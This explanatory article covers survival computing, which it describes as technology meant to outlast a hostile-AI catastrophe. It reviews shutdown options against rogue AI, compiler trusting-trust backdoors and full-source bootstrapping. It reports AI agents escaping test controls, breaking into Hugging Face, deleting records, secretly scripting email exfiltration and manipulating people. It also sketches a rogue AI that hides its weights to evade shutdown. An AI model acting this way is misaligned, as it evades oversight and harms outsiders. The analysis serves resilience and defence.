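# Survival computing: technology meant to keep working outside AI systems and to rebuild after an AI catastrophe

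## What survival computing is and where the idea came from

Survival computing means using computers, and keeping them usable, with very limited access to modern technology or resources. The name comes from Machdyne, a small German company that makes and sells open-source electronics. Machdyne's blog post *Survival Computing* (25 February 2024) originally defined it as "an extreme form of timeless computing". Survival computing includes both running one's own computer and communicating with other machines, such as an industrial control system that one customer had connected to Machdyne devices.

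Survival computing grew out of an older idea, timeless computing. Machdyne (2022) used "timeless" for things that people did a hundred years ago and will probably still do a hundred years from now, such as reading, writing, mathematics and record-keeping. It noted that many of them need only stable, responsive technology, like pen and paper. The design goals in Machdyne's *Timeless computing* follow from this. The machine should last a century or more, its owner should be able to repair it by hand and always restore it to its original state, and anyone should be able to read its designs. A footnote applies the hundred years in both directions, so somebody in the 1920s could have powered the computer and found a way to use it. The company called this property "critical for time travel and post-apocalyptic dystopias".

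These computers are built around an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose owner can change its circuits by loading a new file. According to Machdyne's *FPGA Computing* (October 2023), one of these machines can run Linux one minute and act as a 1980s Nintendo console the next. Machdyne began in 2021 as a division for hardware experiments at an American firm, Lone Dynamics Corporation. An independent German company, Machdyne UG, later took over making and selling the computers.

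In the 2024 post, the company described itself as generally optimistic and treated survival computing as a thought experiment in which nobody takes cheap computation, plentiful electricity or the Internet for granted. It mentioned AI once, in a list of possible causes of hardship alongside war, natural disaster and legislation. The company also had in mind people who lack computers today. The resulting products included storage devices meant to hold data for centuries, a computer that can run from a solar panel, a collection of information for offline machines and a low-power hydroponics kit.

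### The turn to hostile AI

Machdyne already regarded AI as something to keep out of its products. In *Staking a Claim*, an undated post from between August 2022 and October 2023, the company predicted that AI would work its way into operating systems and hardware because most users would demand it, and that those users would gain huge advantages, at least for a time. Machdyne chose to preserve what had proved useful and "to deliberately go no further". It called its computers a last line of defence without saying what they defended against. Privacy was another reason the founder wanted computers that a person could understand and trust at every level. In a post on freedom of thought, the founder wrote that people can write honestly only if they are confident that nobody is reading their drafts, and that modern computers had destroyed that confidence.

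Machdyne's *Superalignment is a Fool’s Errand*, published on 12 February 2025, added the threat of a hostile AI to the idea of survival computing. ("Superalignment" is the effort to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people act as people intend.) The founder had concluded that nobody can reliably prevent or contain a malevolent superintelligence, and proposed "a technological ecosystem that can survive outside of the reach of AI", which people could use to fight back or to rebuild. The founder kept the earlier purpose as a form of insurance, writing that the same ecosystem could serve in other dystopias even if AI turned out mostly harmless.

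The 2025 post ended by announcing a partnership with an organisation called Grai, whose mission is to preserve humanity and to resist malevolent AI "through peaceful strategy". A later Machdyne guide to setting up a private network mentions a small equipment rack that Grai uses for long-term storage, but there is hardly any public information about Grai outside Machdyne's website. Nobody has published who runs it, what money it has or what it has done. In 2026 the founder wrote of having started a "pro-human AI defense company", without naming it. This description is close enough to Grai's mission that the two may be the same, in which case the partnership was between two ventures of the same person, but the founder has not confirmed this.

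Machdyne also sells the devices it recommends. In April 2026 it advertised "survival electronics" on its *About* page; by July it had dropped the word "survival" but kept the long-term storage devices and timeless computers. Machdyne therefore has a commercial reason to believe that the danger is real and that its products help, so its claims about lifespans and security need outside confirmation. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open technology, supported the company's work from June 2023 to January 2026 with money from the European Commission. NLnet's *Machdyne* page describes the aim as a chip design that people can fully audit, understand and trust. The grant is evidence that a funder found this goal worthwhile, but it was never meant to establish whether the machines would survive a hostile AI.

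### Related ideas

Much of what Machdyne proposes already existed under other names. The closest relative is collapse informatics, which Permacomputing wiki's *Collapse computing* defines as designing systems "in the abundant present for use in a future of scarcity". The wiki credits the term to Bill Tomlinson in 2013. The field's best-known product is Collapse OS, an operating system for machines that people would assemble from scavenged parts. Collapse OS's *Why?* predicts that the global supply chain will fail before 2030 and that nobody will be able to make most electronics for decades afterward. GNOME's *Post Collapse Computing Part 3* (2022) applies similar thinking to desktop software. It assumes a failure to stop climate change and plans for a world with little new hardware, scarce electricity and no dependable cloud services.

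Permacomputing starts from ecology. According to bleu255's *Permacomputing*, the artist and programmer Ville-Matias Heikkilä coined the word in 2020 by analogy with permaculture, a method of farming that relies mostly on natural processes. The Permacomputing community wants people to keep hardware in use for as long as possible and run it on as little energy as possible. It also wants software whose source code is easy to check and which people can build up from machine code without circular dependencies. A person afraid of hostile AI would ask for very similar software, although the community did not start from that fear.

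Archivists and librarians practise digital preservation, which means keeping files readable long after the original machines and programs have gone. They copy the files to fresh media, convert old formats and record how to interpret what they keep. Amateurs do similar work. Hackaday's *Surviving the Apocalypse with a Briefcase Full of Pi* (2020) describes a portable library by Evan Meaney that holds geological maps, survival manuals, farming guides and the whole of Wikipedia on storage shielded against an electromagnetic pulse. In March 2026 Machdyne launched a storage system with a claimed data life of up to 200 years, though the product is too new for anyone to have confirmed this in use.

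In civil defence, governments keep reserve stocks, prepare emergency broadcasts and tell households what to store, so that people can get through a war or a flood until normal supply returns. Survival computing also means preparing in advance, but it doesn't assume that normal supply will return or that an official body will still exist to distribute supplies.

All of these related approaches are meant for scarcity, decay or disaster. Unlike a shortage, an intelligent adversary could study people's preparations, look for a weak point and wait. Ten copies of a program in ten cellars protect a community against fire and theft, but not against a deliberate flaw in the program, because every copy would contain it.

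Some survival computing tools may have been made with help from the AI they are meant to guard against. Machdyne's founder admitted in the 2025 post to using AI to generate advertising images, some of which then influenced product designs, and to debug code for communication protocols. The founder wrote that keeping AI and its output out of the ecosystem might be neither possible nor desirable, and the company has since used AI to speed up work on Zeitlos, the operating system it is writing for its computers. Anyone who takes the post seriously has to worry not only that files will become unreadable, as archivists do, but also that readable files will do things their owners don't know about.

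### What an ordinary laptop depends on

Such a flaw could be in many places, even on an ordinary laptop running a word processor. The word processor relies on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for common jobs such as drawing text on the screen. The libraries rely on the operating system, which shares out the memory, disk and processor among programs. Beneath that is firmware, the low-level software that comes with the hardware, starts the machine and controls its parts. The main processor runs some of it, but the disk, Wi-Fi card and battery usually have small processors and firmware of their own, which the owner rarely sees. At the bottom are the chips. Engineers call all these layers together the stack. Each layer has to trust the ones below it, because a corrupt lower layer can falsify the result of any check that runs above it.

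The laptop also depends on distant machines. It may need one company's server to check the user's password, another to check the word processor's licence, and a third to supply updates. Web browsers accept a site only if it has a valid certificate, a digital credential that expires, so somebody has to keep issuing new ones. An AI assistant in the word processor typically runs in a data centre and stops working if that service shuts down. Many people notice these dependencies only when one fails. A laptop that works offline for an afternoon may still fail after a year.

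An air gap is the practice of deliberately keeping a computer off every network. It stops outsiders from sending commands to the machine or taking data from it over a network. It does not protect against code that was already on the machine when the owner disconnected it. The owner will also eventually want to copy in a file from elsewhere, which could bring in new code.

The laptop also depends on how its software was made. Programmers write source code, which a trained person can read. A processor can run only machine code, long strings of numbers that stand for elementary operations such as adding two values or jumping to another instruction. A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code. Reading a word processor's source code therefore shows what the program should do, but it shows what the laptop will actually do only if the compiler translated it faithfully.

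A compiler is itself a program, so an earlier compiler had to translate its source code, and that one came from a still earlier one. Bootstrapping means building a complex system step by step from a much simpler one, which in principle gives this chain a starting point that a person can inspect. Most suppliers skip this process. *Finding bottom turtle*, on blog.dave.tf, explains that tracing the chain of components back in most versions of Linux eventually leads to a package of ready-made machine code that the system cannot rebuild from source. Such code is called a binary seed, and everyone who builds on it has to take it on trust.

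The laptop's hardware also comes from many companies. Engineers design the processor with complex software, a specialised factory makes it using equipment and chemicals from many other firms, and another company solders it to a board with parts from dozens of suppliers. These companies, and the people who contributed code and tools, make up the laptop's supply chain. Collapse OS's creator worries that this chain will break. An intelligent adversary could also keep the chain working and use it to deliver something harmful.

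The main defence against that second worry is auditing, which means examining a thing closely enough to establish what it does. Openness is necessary for this but not enough. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is public, but it has tens of millions of lines, far more than one person could read carefully. Here "auditable" therefore means both open enough and small enough for one person or a small group to check.

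### Three requirements

A computer must meet three requirements to stay useful during or after an AI catastrophe, and many existing machines meet only one.

Independence from AI services means that the computer works, and its users can maintain it, without an AI system run by someone else. Maintenance is the harder part. A community whose programmers can fix a fault only by asking an AI assistant is not independent, even if the computer never goes online. The requirement leaves open whether AI may have helped write the software, and it permits an AI model stored on the machine itself. Such a model has trouble meeting the next requirement, because nobody can yet determine how it will behave by reading its internal numbers.

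Checkability means that people can audit the whole stack, including the compiler and the chips. In collapse informatics, the purpose is maintenance, since people can repair only what they understand. In survival computing after 2025, audits are also a way to find out whether the machine serves its owner. An air-gapped office laptop may work for years without outside systems and still fail this requirement completely.

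A system can rebuild itself if people can recreate it with what they have at hand. Digital Trends quotes the Collapse OS version of this goal, in which one capable and creative person builds and installs the system from scavenged parts "without external resources". In a weaker version, a group might be able to recompile all its software on surviving computers but not build a replacement when the last one fails. Machdyne's products are in roughly this position. Owners can change the circuits inside an FPGA but cannot manufacture one, and in August 2022 the company was waiting for chip supplies to improve before it could raise production.

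The requirements are also in tension. A community that wants to rebuild everything needs compilers, chip-design software, manuals and test equipment, and somebody has to check each of them. A system small enough for one person to read in full may lack the tools to reproduce itself.

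## Which AI catastrophes would leave people able to use it

A computer that meets these requirements is useful only if someone survives to use it and whatever caused the catastrophe does not reach the computer too. An AI that killed everyone would leave no users, whereas a government that shut down the Internet to stop an AI could leave millions of people with working laptops they can no longer log in to.

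### Machdyne's argument

Machdyne's 2025 post describes preparing for one catastrophe, a malevolent superintelligence that nobody could permanently contain. The founder called it "a coin toss" whether each superintelligence would be malevolent, however careful its makers were, because less intelligent beings cannot predict its behaviour. The founder concluded that a malevolent one was inevitable, and so wanted technology beyond its reach. The founder thought that superintelligence might arrive in two minutes or 200 years, and that only an immediate shutdown of the Internet, which nobody would order, might significantly reduce the risk.

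The coin toss is the weakest step. The founder moved from "we cannot tell" to "both are equally probable", but ignorance doesn't settle a probability, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only possibilities are malevolent and benevolent, each gets a half, but if a system can also be indifferent to people, each gets a third. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) summarises an older argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that even an indifferent superintelligence could be disastrous, simply by pursuing goals in which human welfare plays no part.

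The conclusion holds even if the chance that each superintelligence is malevolent is far below 50%, provided that enough are built. If companies and governments build n superintelligences, each with an independent probability p of being malevolent, the probability that at least one is malevolent is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 50%, five systems give a probability of 97%. With p at only 1%, about 300 systems give a probability of 95%.

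That calculation assumes the systems are independent. A few companies train the most capable systems using similar methods, so a flaw in the method could affect all the systems and a sound method could protect them all. If every system turned out alike, building a hundred would carry the same risk as building one. Real systems are presumably somewhere between identical and fully independent. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong, but a person could reject the word and still think the danger worth preparing for. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That is one person's judgement, and it concerns extinction, which would leave nobody to use a stored computer.

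### Why an AI might not reach everyone

An AI that nobody can contain would probably also reach a few people with simple computers. The founder admitted that a malevolent AI "might find a way in" even to a carefully audited ecosystem. The founder's tentative answer was simplicity, because a person can unplug a computer that is trying to kill them, and the world would be safer with fewer "unpullable plugs". Simplicity does reduce the number of places where hostile code can hide. But if people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do, they cannot be sure that a simple computer will stop it.

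People could more plausibly use survival computing after a catastrophe caused by an AI that is not all-powerful. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a rogue AI at roughly human level that decides not to design a more capable successor, because it would first have to work out in secret how to make the successor keep its goals, which it judges too risky. Instead, it escapes and tries to secure its own survival. Such an AI could be very dangerous and still lack the means to search every cellar where people might keep working computers.

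Dubber and Lazar reach a similar conclusion from military technology. They argue that AI tools can already carry out most stages of a cyberattack on their own or nearly so, but still lack a reliable way to direct the whole operation. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber weapon. Such a weapon would not need to be superintelligent to damage electricity, fuel and water supplies, because software can copy itself without fuel or ammunition, while a robot needs both, as well as maintenance. An AI might therefore do enormous harm to everything on a network but be unable to reach a farmhouse that isn't on one.

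Physical limits also give people some protection against a cleverer opponent. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligence if their defences rest on physical and mathematical constraints that it cannot get around. To operate worldwide, an AI needs data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. To attack a computer with no cable or radio, it needs somebody to carry something to the machine, and people can be tricked into doing that. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to manipulate people to get results. Hindustan Times counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI that can do this could still reach a community that exchanges files and talks to strangers,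 even if all the community's computers are offline.

An AI might also leave isolated people alone because they do not interfere with it. Machdyne gave two uses for its ecosystem, rebuilding and fighting back, and people would be more likely to be left alone if they were rebuilding. A hostile AI would have much more reason to attack a group using an old computer to plan sabotage than a village using the same computer to keep seed records.

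Survival computing therefore matters against a hostile AI only if the AI is strong enough to ruin or take over the networks, but too weak, too constrained or too uninterested to pursue the people who have stopped using them.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are evidence about the lower end of that range. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) when the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the Internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, they communicated through unauthorised channels, used login details that Hugging Face had left exposed, ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one. Hindustan Times reports that they were looking for the answers to the test. The break-in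 lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which it had mistakenly connected its tests to the Internet. In one, its model Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Wider use of agents and closer attention from journalists could account for some of the increase.

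AI agents have left test environments, cooperated without permission and attacked outsiders before their operators noticed. None of these agents is known to have kept its access for long when its owner tried to remove it, and none damaged critical infrastructure. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by a software company executive, attributes the incidents to badly configured tests and poor network monitoring.

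In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole Internet with a persistent botnet, a large network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK reports that cybersecurity experts doubt this, because the Internet is fragmented and the botnet would need a lot of resources. A smaller attack could still do serious damage, since banks, airlines and many other services rely on a few providers.

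In November, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the bank JPMorgan Chase all suffered disruptions. The US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible, but said he was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks. The explanations were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Officials and the companies found no evidence of malicious AI. Customers who cannot get at their money need a fallback whatever the cause, so there is reason to value survival computing regardless of one's view of AI.

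### What survives, and what the computers must do

The kinds of catastrophe differ in what they leave behind, and so in what they demand of the stack.

| Catastrophe | What survives | What the stack must do | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Perhaps some machines | Nothing, since it has no users | None |
| A hostile AI compromises networked machines | People, paper, offline computers and some local power | Work without any connection and let people check whatever they bring in | High, but only if the AI does not pursue offline groups |
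| People shut down networks, data centres or power | Most people and institutions, and most hardware | Start without remote servers, run on little power and keep essential services going locally | High, if hospitals, utilities and others have installed it beforehand |
| AI services disappear | Hardware, networks and institutions | Let people do and maintain the work without AI | Moderate, since people can also revert to older software or paper |
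| People slowly lose skill and control | Nearly everything except the skills | Give people systems that they can understand, repair and practise on | Low in a cupboard, higher in regular use |

People could lose AI services without any AI turning hostile. A provider could go bankrupt, a court could order a model offline, or a company could withdraw a dangerous system that thousands of customers relied on for their work. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a national AI strategy should include resilience and risk management as AI becomes part of economic, technical and social systems. According to Hindustan Times, several American banks are already reviewing how to stop AI agents that exceed their authority, and India's central bank proposed in draft guidance in June 2026 that financial firms should be able to suspend or deactivate their models. Banks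 that use AI to approve loans would also need staff who can approve them without it.

In what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", institutions come to depend on AI over years, people forget how to do the work, and oversight weakens until nobody can effectively take control back. Stored computers would do little about this, and there may never be a day when anyone decides to use them. Teaching school pupils to repair a small computer, or having water company staff run the plant by hand one day each month, would do more because people would keep the skills. Even so, a few thousand skilled hobbyists would not give the public back its influence over an economy run by AI.

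### When people shut things down on purpose

Much of the damage to ordinary computing could come from people trying to stop an AI. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three ways the United States might act quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. It excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

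One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that induce high voltages in wires on the ground. A pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long and possibly destroy the small components connected to it. But a metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be better shielded than homes. Each warhead would also produce a field above three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war.

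The pulse would affect some computers more than others. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so equipment on long cables is especially vulnerable, and a small computer stored unplugged in a metal box would probably do better than a desktop on an office network. How much better is unknown, because Vermeer sees no way to find out the real effects without setting off a pulse. A slower part of the pulse could also wreck the power grid, so the computer's owner would need another source of power.

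Shutting down the Internet would leave the computers intact but cut them off from each other. Vermeer considered three methods:

- **Routing:** The operators of the largest networks could withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. Most of the Internet would become unreachable, but the United States would need control of nearly all these operators at once, and most are probably abroad.
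- **Names:** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired.
- **Physical connections:** Crews could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, of which there are more than 1,500, and the undersea cables that carry almost all traffic between continents. Vermeer thinks that complete disconnection is infeasible, but that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

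A laptop would still start after any of these, and people in the same building could still share files over a local network. Logins, licence checks and certificate renewals that depend on distant servers would begin to fail. Losing the domain name system would probably hurt people more than the AI, which might use numerical addresses instead. None of the three methods would remove the AI from machines it already occupied.

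The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves between computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an Internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too. Digital vermin would look like an attack to the owner of an ordinary computer, because unknown code would take over the machine and slow it down. Vermeer treats a kill switch for the vermin as desirable but optional, partly because the rogue AI might exploit it. The vermin could therefore outlast the crisis, and survivors would then need either computers that had never joined the network or a trusted way to wipe and reload the others.

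Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread, so prevention is most important, and governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND sessions in which participants played senior American security officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack. Many participants similarly thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue AI agents were responsible and had spread that widely. They also chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and they wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. Vermeer worked on both studies, so they are not independent, and role-play is better evidence of what officials would worry about than of how an AI would behave.

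### Would cheaper shutdowns be likelier?

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, uses a definition of loss of control in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". No response plan helps once it is impossible, so people can only work beforehand to make it "extremely costly" instead. For example, robots could stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass.

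For the costly cases, he separates accidents from attacks. If AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, automatic circuit breakers can stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply. An AI that works against its operators calls for a series of increasingly severe measures, and officials should keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He also groups the measures into three classes:

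- **Class 0** affects no more than about one data centre.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, such as networks, computing facilities and robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power, and could harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

Gruetzemacher says that officials should use a class of measures only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. Anything that reduces the harm from a shutdown therefore means that a less damaging incident can justify one. He adds that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown in time if they expect its harm to be manageable.

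The strongest case for survival computing is a deliberate shutdown of networks to stop a hostile AI, since this does not require civilisation to collapse or a small computer to defeat a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicines and power, but he also warns that supply chains depend so heavily on digital systems that an outage of several days could cause a catastrophe. If a region's hospitals kept local copies of patient records, its water plants could run without remote servers, and its food warehouses could track stock offline, a minister could order a month without networks and expect hardship instead of mass death. Gruetzemacher also argues that a credible threat of shutdown could deter a hostile AI, although this assumes that the AI weighs its chances and knows about the preparations.

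He offers no past decision, survey or experiment to show that preparation changes what leaders do. It seems reasonable that leaders would more readily choose an option that does less harm, but even a president willing to accept that harm would face other obstacles. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, October 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally stop an AI by cutting off its electricity. Officials might not know where the AI was running. Backup generators and batteries could keep the data centre going, as on-site backup power did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection. If the company refused to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts.

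Political leaders' confidence does not guarantee that AI can be stopped. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reported President Trump's remark that "we always have something to stop them". The British government rejected a proposed kill-switch amendment to its cybersecurity bill. According to TechRadar, it argued that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. Making hospitals more resilient would not stop that either.

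Scale is another difficulty. A few thousand privately owned computers would barely reduce the harm a shutdown does to millions of patients, commuters and shoppers. Simple offline systems would make a noticeable difference only if utilities, hospitals and food distributors adopted them and practised using them. Machdyne's products are not at that scale, and Gruetzemacher's argument supports the general idea much more than it supports any particular device.

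Easily checked computers would also be useful after a successful shutdown. An AI that has been stopped may still exist, and the threat could return when the networks are switched back on. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI that splits its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and hides the pieces on many consumer devices. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the AI when people become less vigilant. The surest remedy would be to leave the networks off indefinitely or to replace both the networks and the computers, though he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage already threatened humanity's survival. People would then need machines they knew to be clean, both to use in the meantime and to build the replacements. A small, auditable stack would suit this better than laptops with unknown firmware.

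### Is it worth the effort?

The rough calculation below shows which assumptions matter, but all its numbers are invented. Harm is in arbitrary units, with human extinction set at 1,000, and the probabilities cover the next 30 years. The last column is the product of the other four.

| Catastrophe | Probability | Harm | Chance that the computers are usable | Share of harm they prevent | Expected benefit |
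|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Hostile AI on the networks | 2% | 100 | 20% | 5% | 0.020 |
| Deliberate shutdown | 3% | 20 | 80% | 5% | 0.024 |
| Loss of AI services | 20% | 2 | 90% | 5% | 0.018 |
| Slow loss of skill and control | 20% | 50 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.005 |

The expected benefits total 0.067. The hostile AI that worried Machdyne contributes less than a third of that, even though it is the second most harmful event in the table, because the computers often wouldn't survive it. Assuming a more dangerous AI doesn't necessarily raise the expected benefit. If its probability rose to 50% but the chance that the computers were usable fell to 0.2%, the expected benefit would drop from 0.020 to 0.005.

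The table leaves out how preparation could affect leaders' decisions to order a shutdown. Suppose that a timely shutdown could prevent one in five extinction scenarios, and that preparation made leaders one percentage point more likely to order it. The expected benefit would be 5% × 20% × 1% × 1,000, or 0.1, which is more than all the direct benefits together. Making shutdowns easier would also lead to more unnecessary ones. If preparation raised the chance of an unnecessary shutdown by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm would be 0.1% × 20, or 0.02. At 0.5 percentage points, the harm would be 0.1, which would cancel the benefit.

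The share of harm that computers could prevent may also be lower than 5%. Gruetzemacher cites research suggesting that faster recovery after a catastrophe reduces the risk of permanent ruin, and that it also matters whether knowledge and democratic government survive. Stored records and working computers could help with both, but people need food first. He suggests that food is probably the easiest area to make more resilient, and says that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. Food also comes before computers in a refuge, a stocked shelter where a small group tries to outlast a disaster.

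The money and talent spent on survival computing might do more good if they went into preventing the catastrophe. With the same invented harms, work that cut the risk of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points would be worth 0.1, more than the direct benefits of survival computing. It is unclear how much the two compete. People who design simple circuit boards are not necessarily people who could make advanced AI safe, and Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is easier to achieve politically than a slowdown in AI development. At its present size, survival computing probably takes little money or talent away from prevention, but a national programme costing billions would probably take much more.

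The risk of complacency is harder to dismiss. If a fallback made governments or AI companies feel safe enough to take slightly more risk, and the chance of extinction rose from 5% to 5.02%, the expected harm would be 0.2, which would outweigh all the benefits in the calculation. Nobody has measured whether preparing for an AI catastrophe has this effect. It might instead make officials more cautious about AI, for example after they had tried to run a hospital for a week without networks.

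## Building all software from a seed small enough to read

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in a lecture published in 1984 that reading a compiler's source code and recompiling it does not ensure that the compiler translates faithfully.

### A backdoor that leaves no trace in the source

The attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) relies on two facts about programming. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, usually by storing its text as data and printing that data twice in different forms. A compiler can also retain information that has been removed from its source code. Thompson's example was \v, which C programmers write for the vertical tab character. To add it to the compiler, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The programmer can then replace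 the 11 with \v, because the newly installed compiler already translates \v as 11. Every later compiler built from that source still contains the number, although the source code no longer does.

Thompson used the same process to hide a backdoor, a secret way into the system:

1. He added code to the C compiler that checked whether it was compiling the Unix login program. If so, it altered the result so that login accepted a secret password as well as the user's real one.
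2. He added more code that checked whether the compiler was compiling itself. If so, it inserted both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this altered source code once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both additions from the source code.

Someone reading the source code of the compiler or the login program would now find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler would insert the backdoor again when both were recompiled from that source.

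For *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained the original backdoor code from Thompson and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. The code was 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Cox rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source code, and the secret password still let him in as the administrator. Thompson had once let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the altered compiler. The group noticed that the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the backdoor. They eventually broke the copying mechanism, but by Thompson's account they never worked out what it was.

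Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the possibility in a 1974 US Air Force security review, as the security researcher David A. Wheeler (2009) recounts in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Criminals have since used simpler versions. In 2015 hackers persuaded app developers to use a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The security company FireEye estimated that the tampered copy put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Developers could fix this by installing a clean copy of Xcode. Thompson's version is worse because there may be no clean copy to install.

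Thompson warned that any program that handles other programs could carry such an attack. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* with strip, a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. They attacked NixOS, a version of Linux built from a binary seed of roughly twenty ready-made programs, and replaced only strip in that seed. The altered tool modified each new copy of strip the build produced, and the last copy modified nearly every program in a complete graphical installer. Every package still built successfully, the source code and build instructions stayed clean, and the finished system kept no reference to the seed.

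A large change to a compiler's source code can stop Thompson's attack from spreading, because the backdoor relies on matching specific text in that code. The attack on strip doesn't depend on source code, so such changes don't stop it. It also reaches programs in any language, because strip processes all of them. The researchers' backdoor only printed a harmless message, and their attacker had to be able to change the seed before the developers adopted it. Still, a community that stored a compromised seed with clean source code would recreate the backdoor every time it rebuilt its software.

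### From 357 bytes to a modern compiler

Bootstrapping addresses the problem by replacing the seed with one a person can read. Guix, a free package manager and Linux distribution, adopted such a seed in 2023. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) describes more than 22,000 packages, all built up from one 357-byte program.

That program is hex0, which only turns each pair of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F) into one byte. For example, it turns the characters 58 into the byte that makes an x86 processor (the type in most PCs) fetch the last value that the running program set aside. It ignores the rest of a line after a semicolon or a hash sign, so a programmer can explain each byte in English beside it.

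The source code of hex0 is a list of such pairs with comments. Anyone can remove the comments and convert the pairs into bytes to get the exact program. Guix therefore counts the 357 bytes as source code, even though they are also machine code. A person with a processor manual could check by hand that each pair does what its comment says, without relying on any compiler.

Each program in the chain then builds a slightly more convenient one:

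| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns written hexadecimal into machine code |
| hex1 and hex2 | Let programmers name a place in the program instead of working out its distance in bytes |
| M0, a macro assembler | Lets programmers write short names for instructions instead of numbers |
| cc_x86 and M2-Planet | Compile a simple part of the C language |
| GNU Mes | Runs programs in the language Scheme, including a more capable C compiler |
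| TinyCC | Compiles most ordinary C programs |
| GCC | Compiles the rest of the system, including newer versions of itself |

Jeremiah Orians created stage0-posix, the package that covers the stages up to M2-Planet. Its README mentions an even smaller seed of 256 bytes. One person can read either seed in a day, so the exact size hardly matters.

Reading 357 bytes at one byte a minute takes just under six hours. Guix (2020) reported that it had cut its seed to about 60 MiB, a quarter of the original size, so the original was roughly 250 million bytes. Reading the original at the same pace would take about 475 years without a break. This comparison understates the difference in effort, because hex0 has comments beside its bytes and a ready-made compiler does not.

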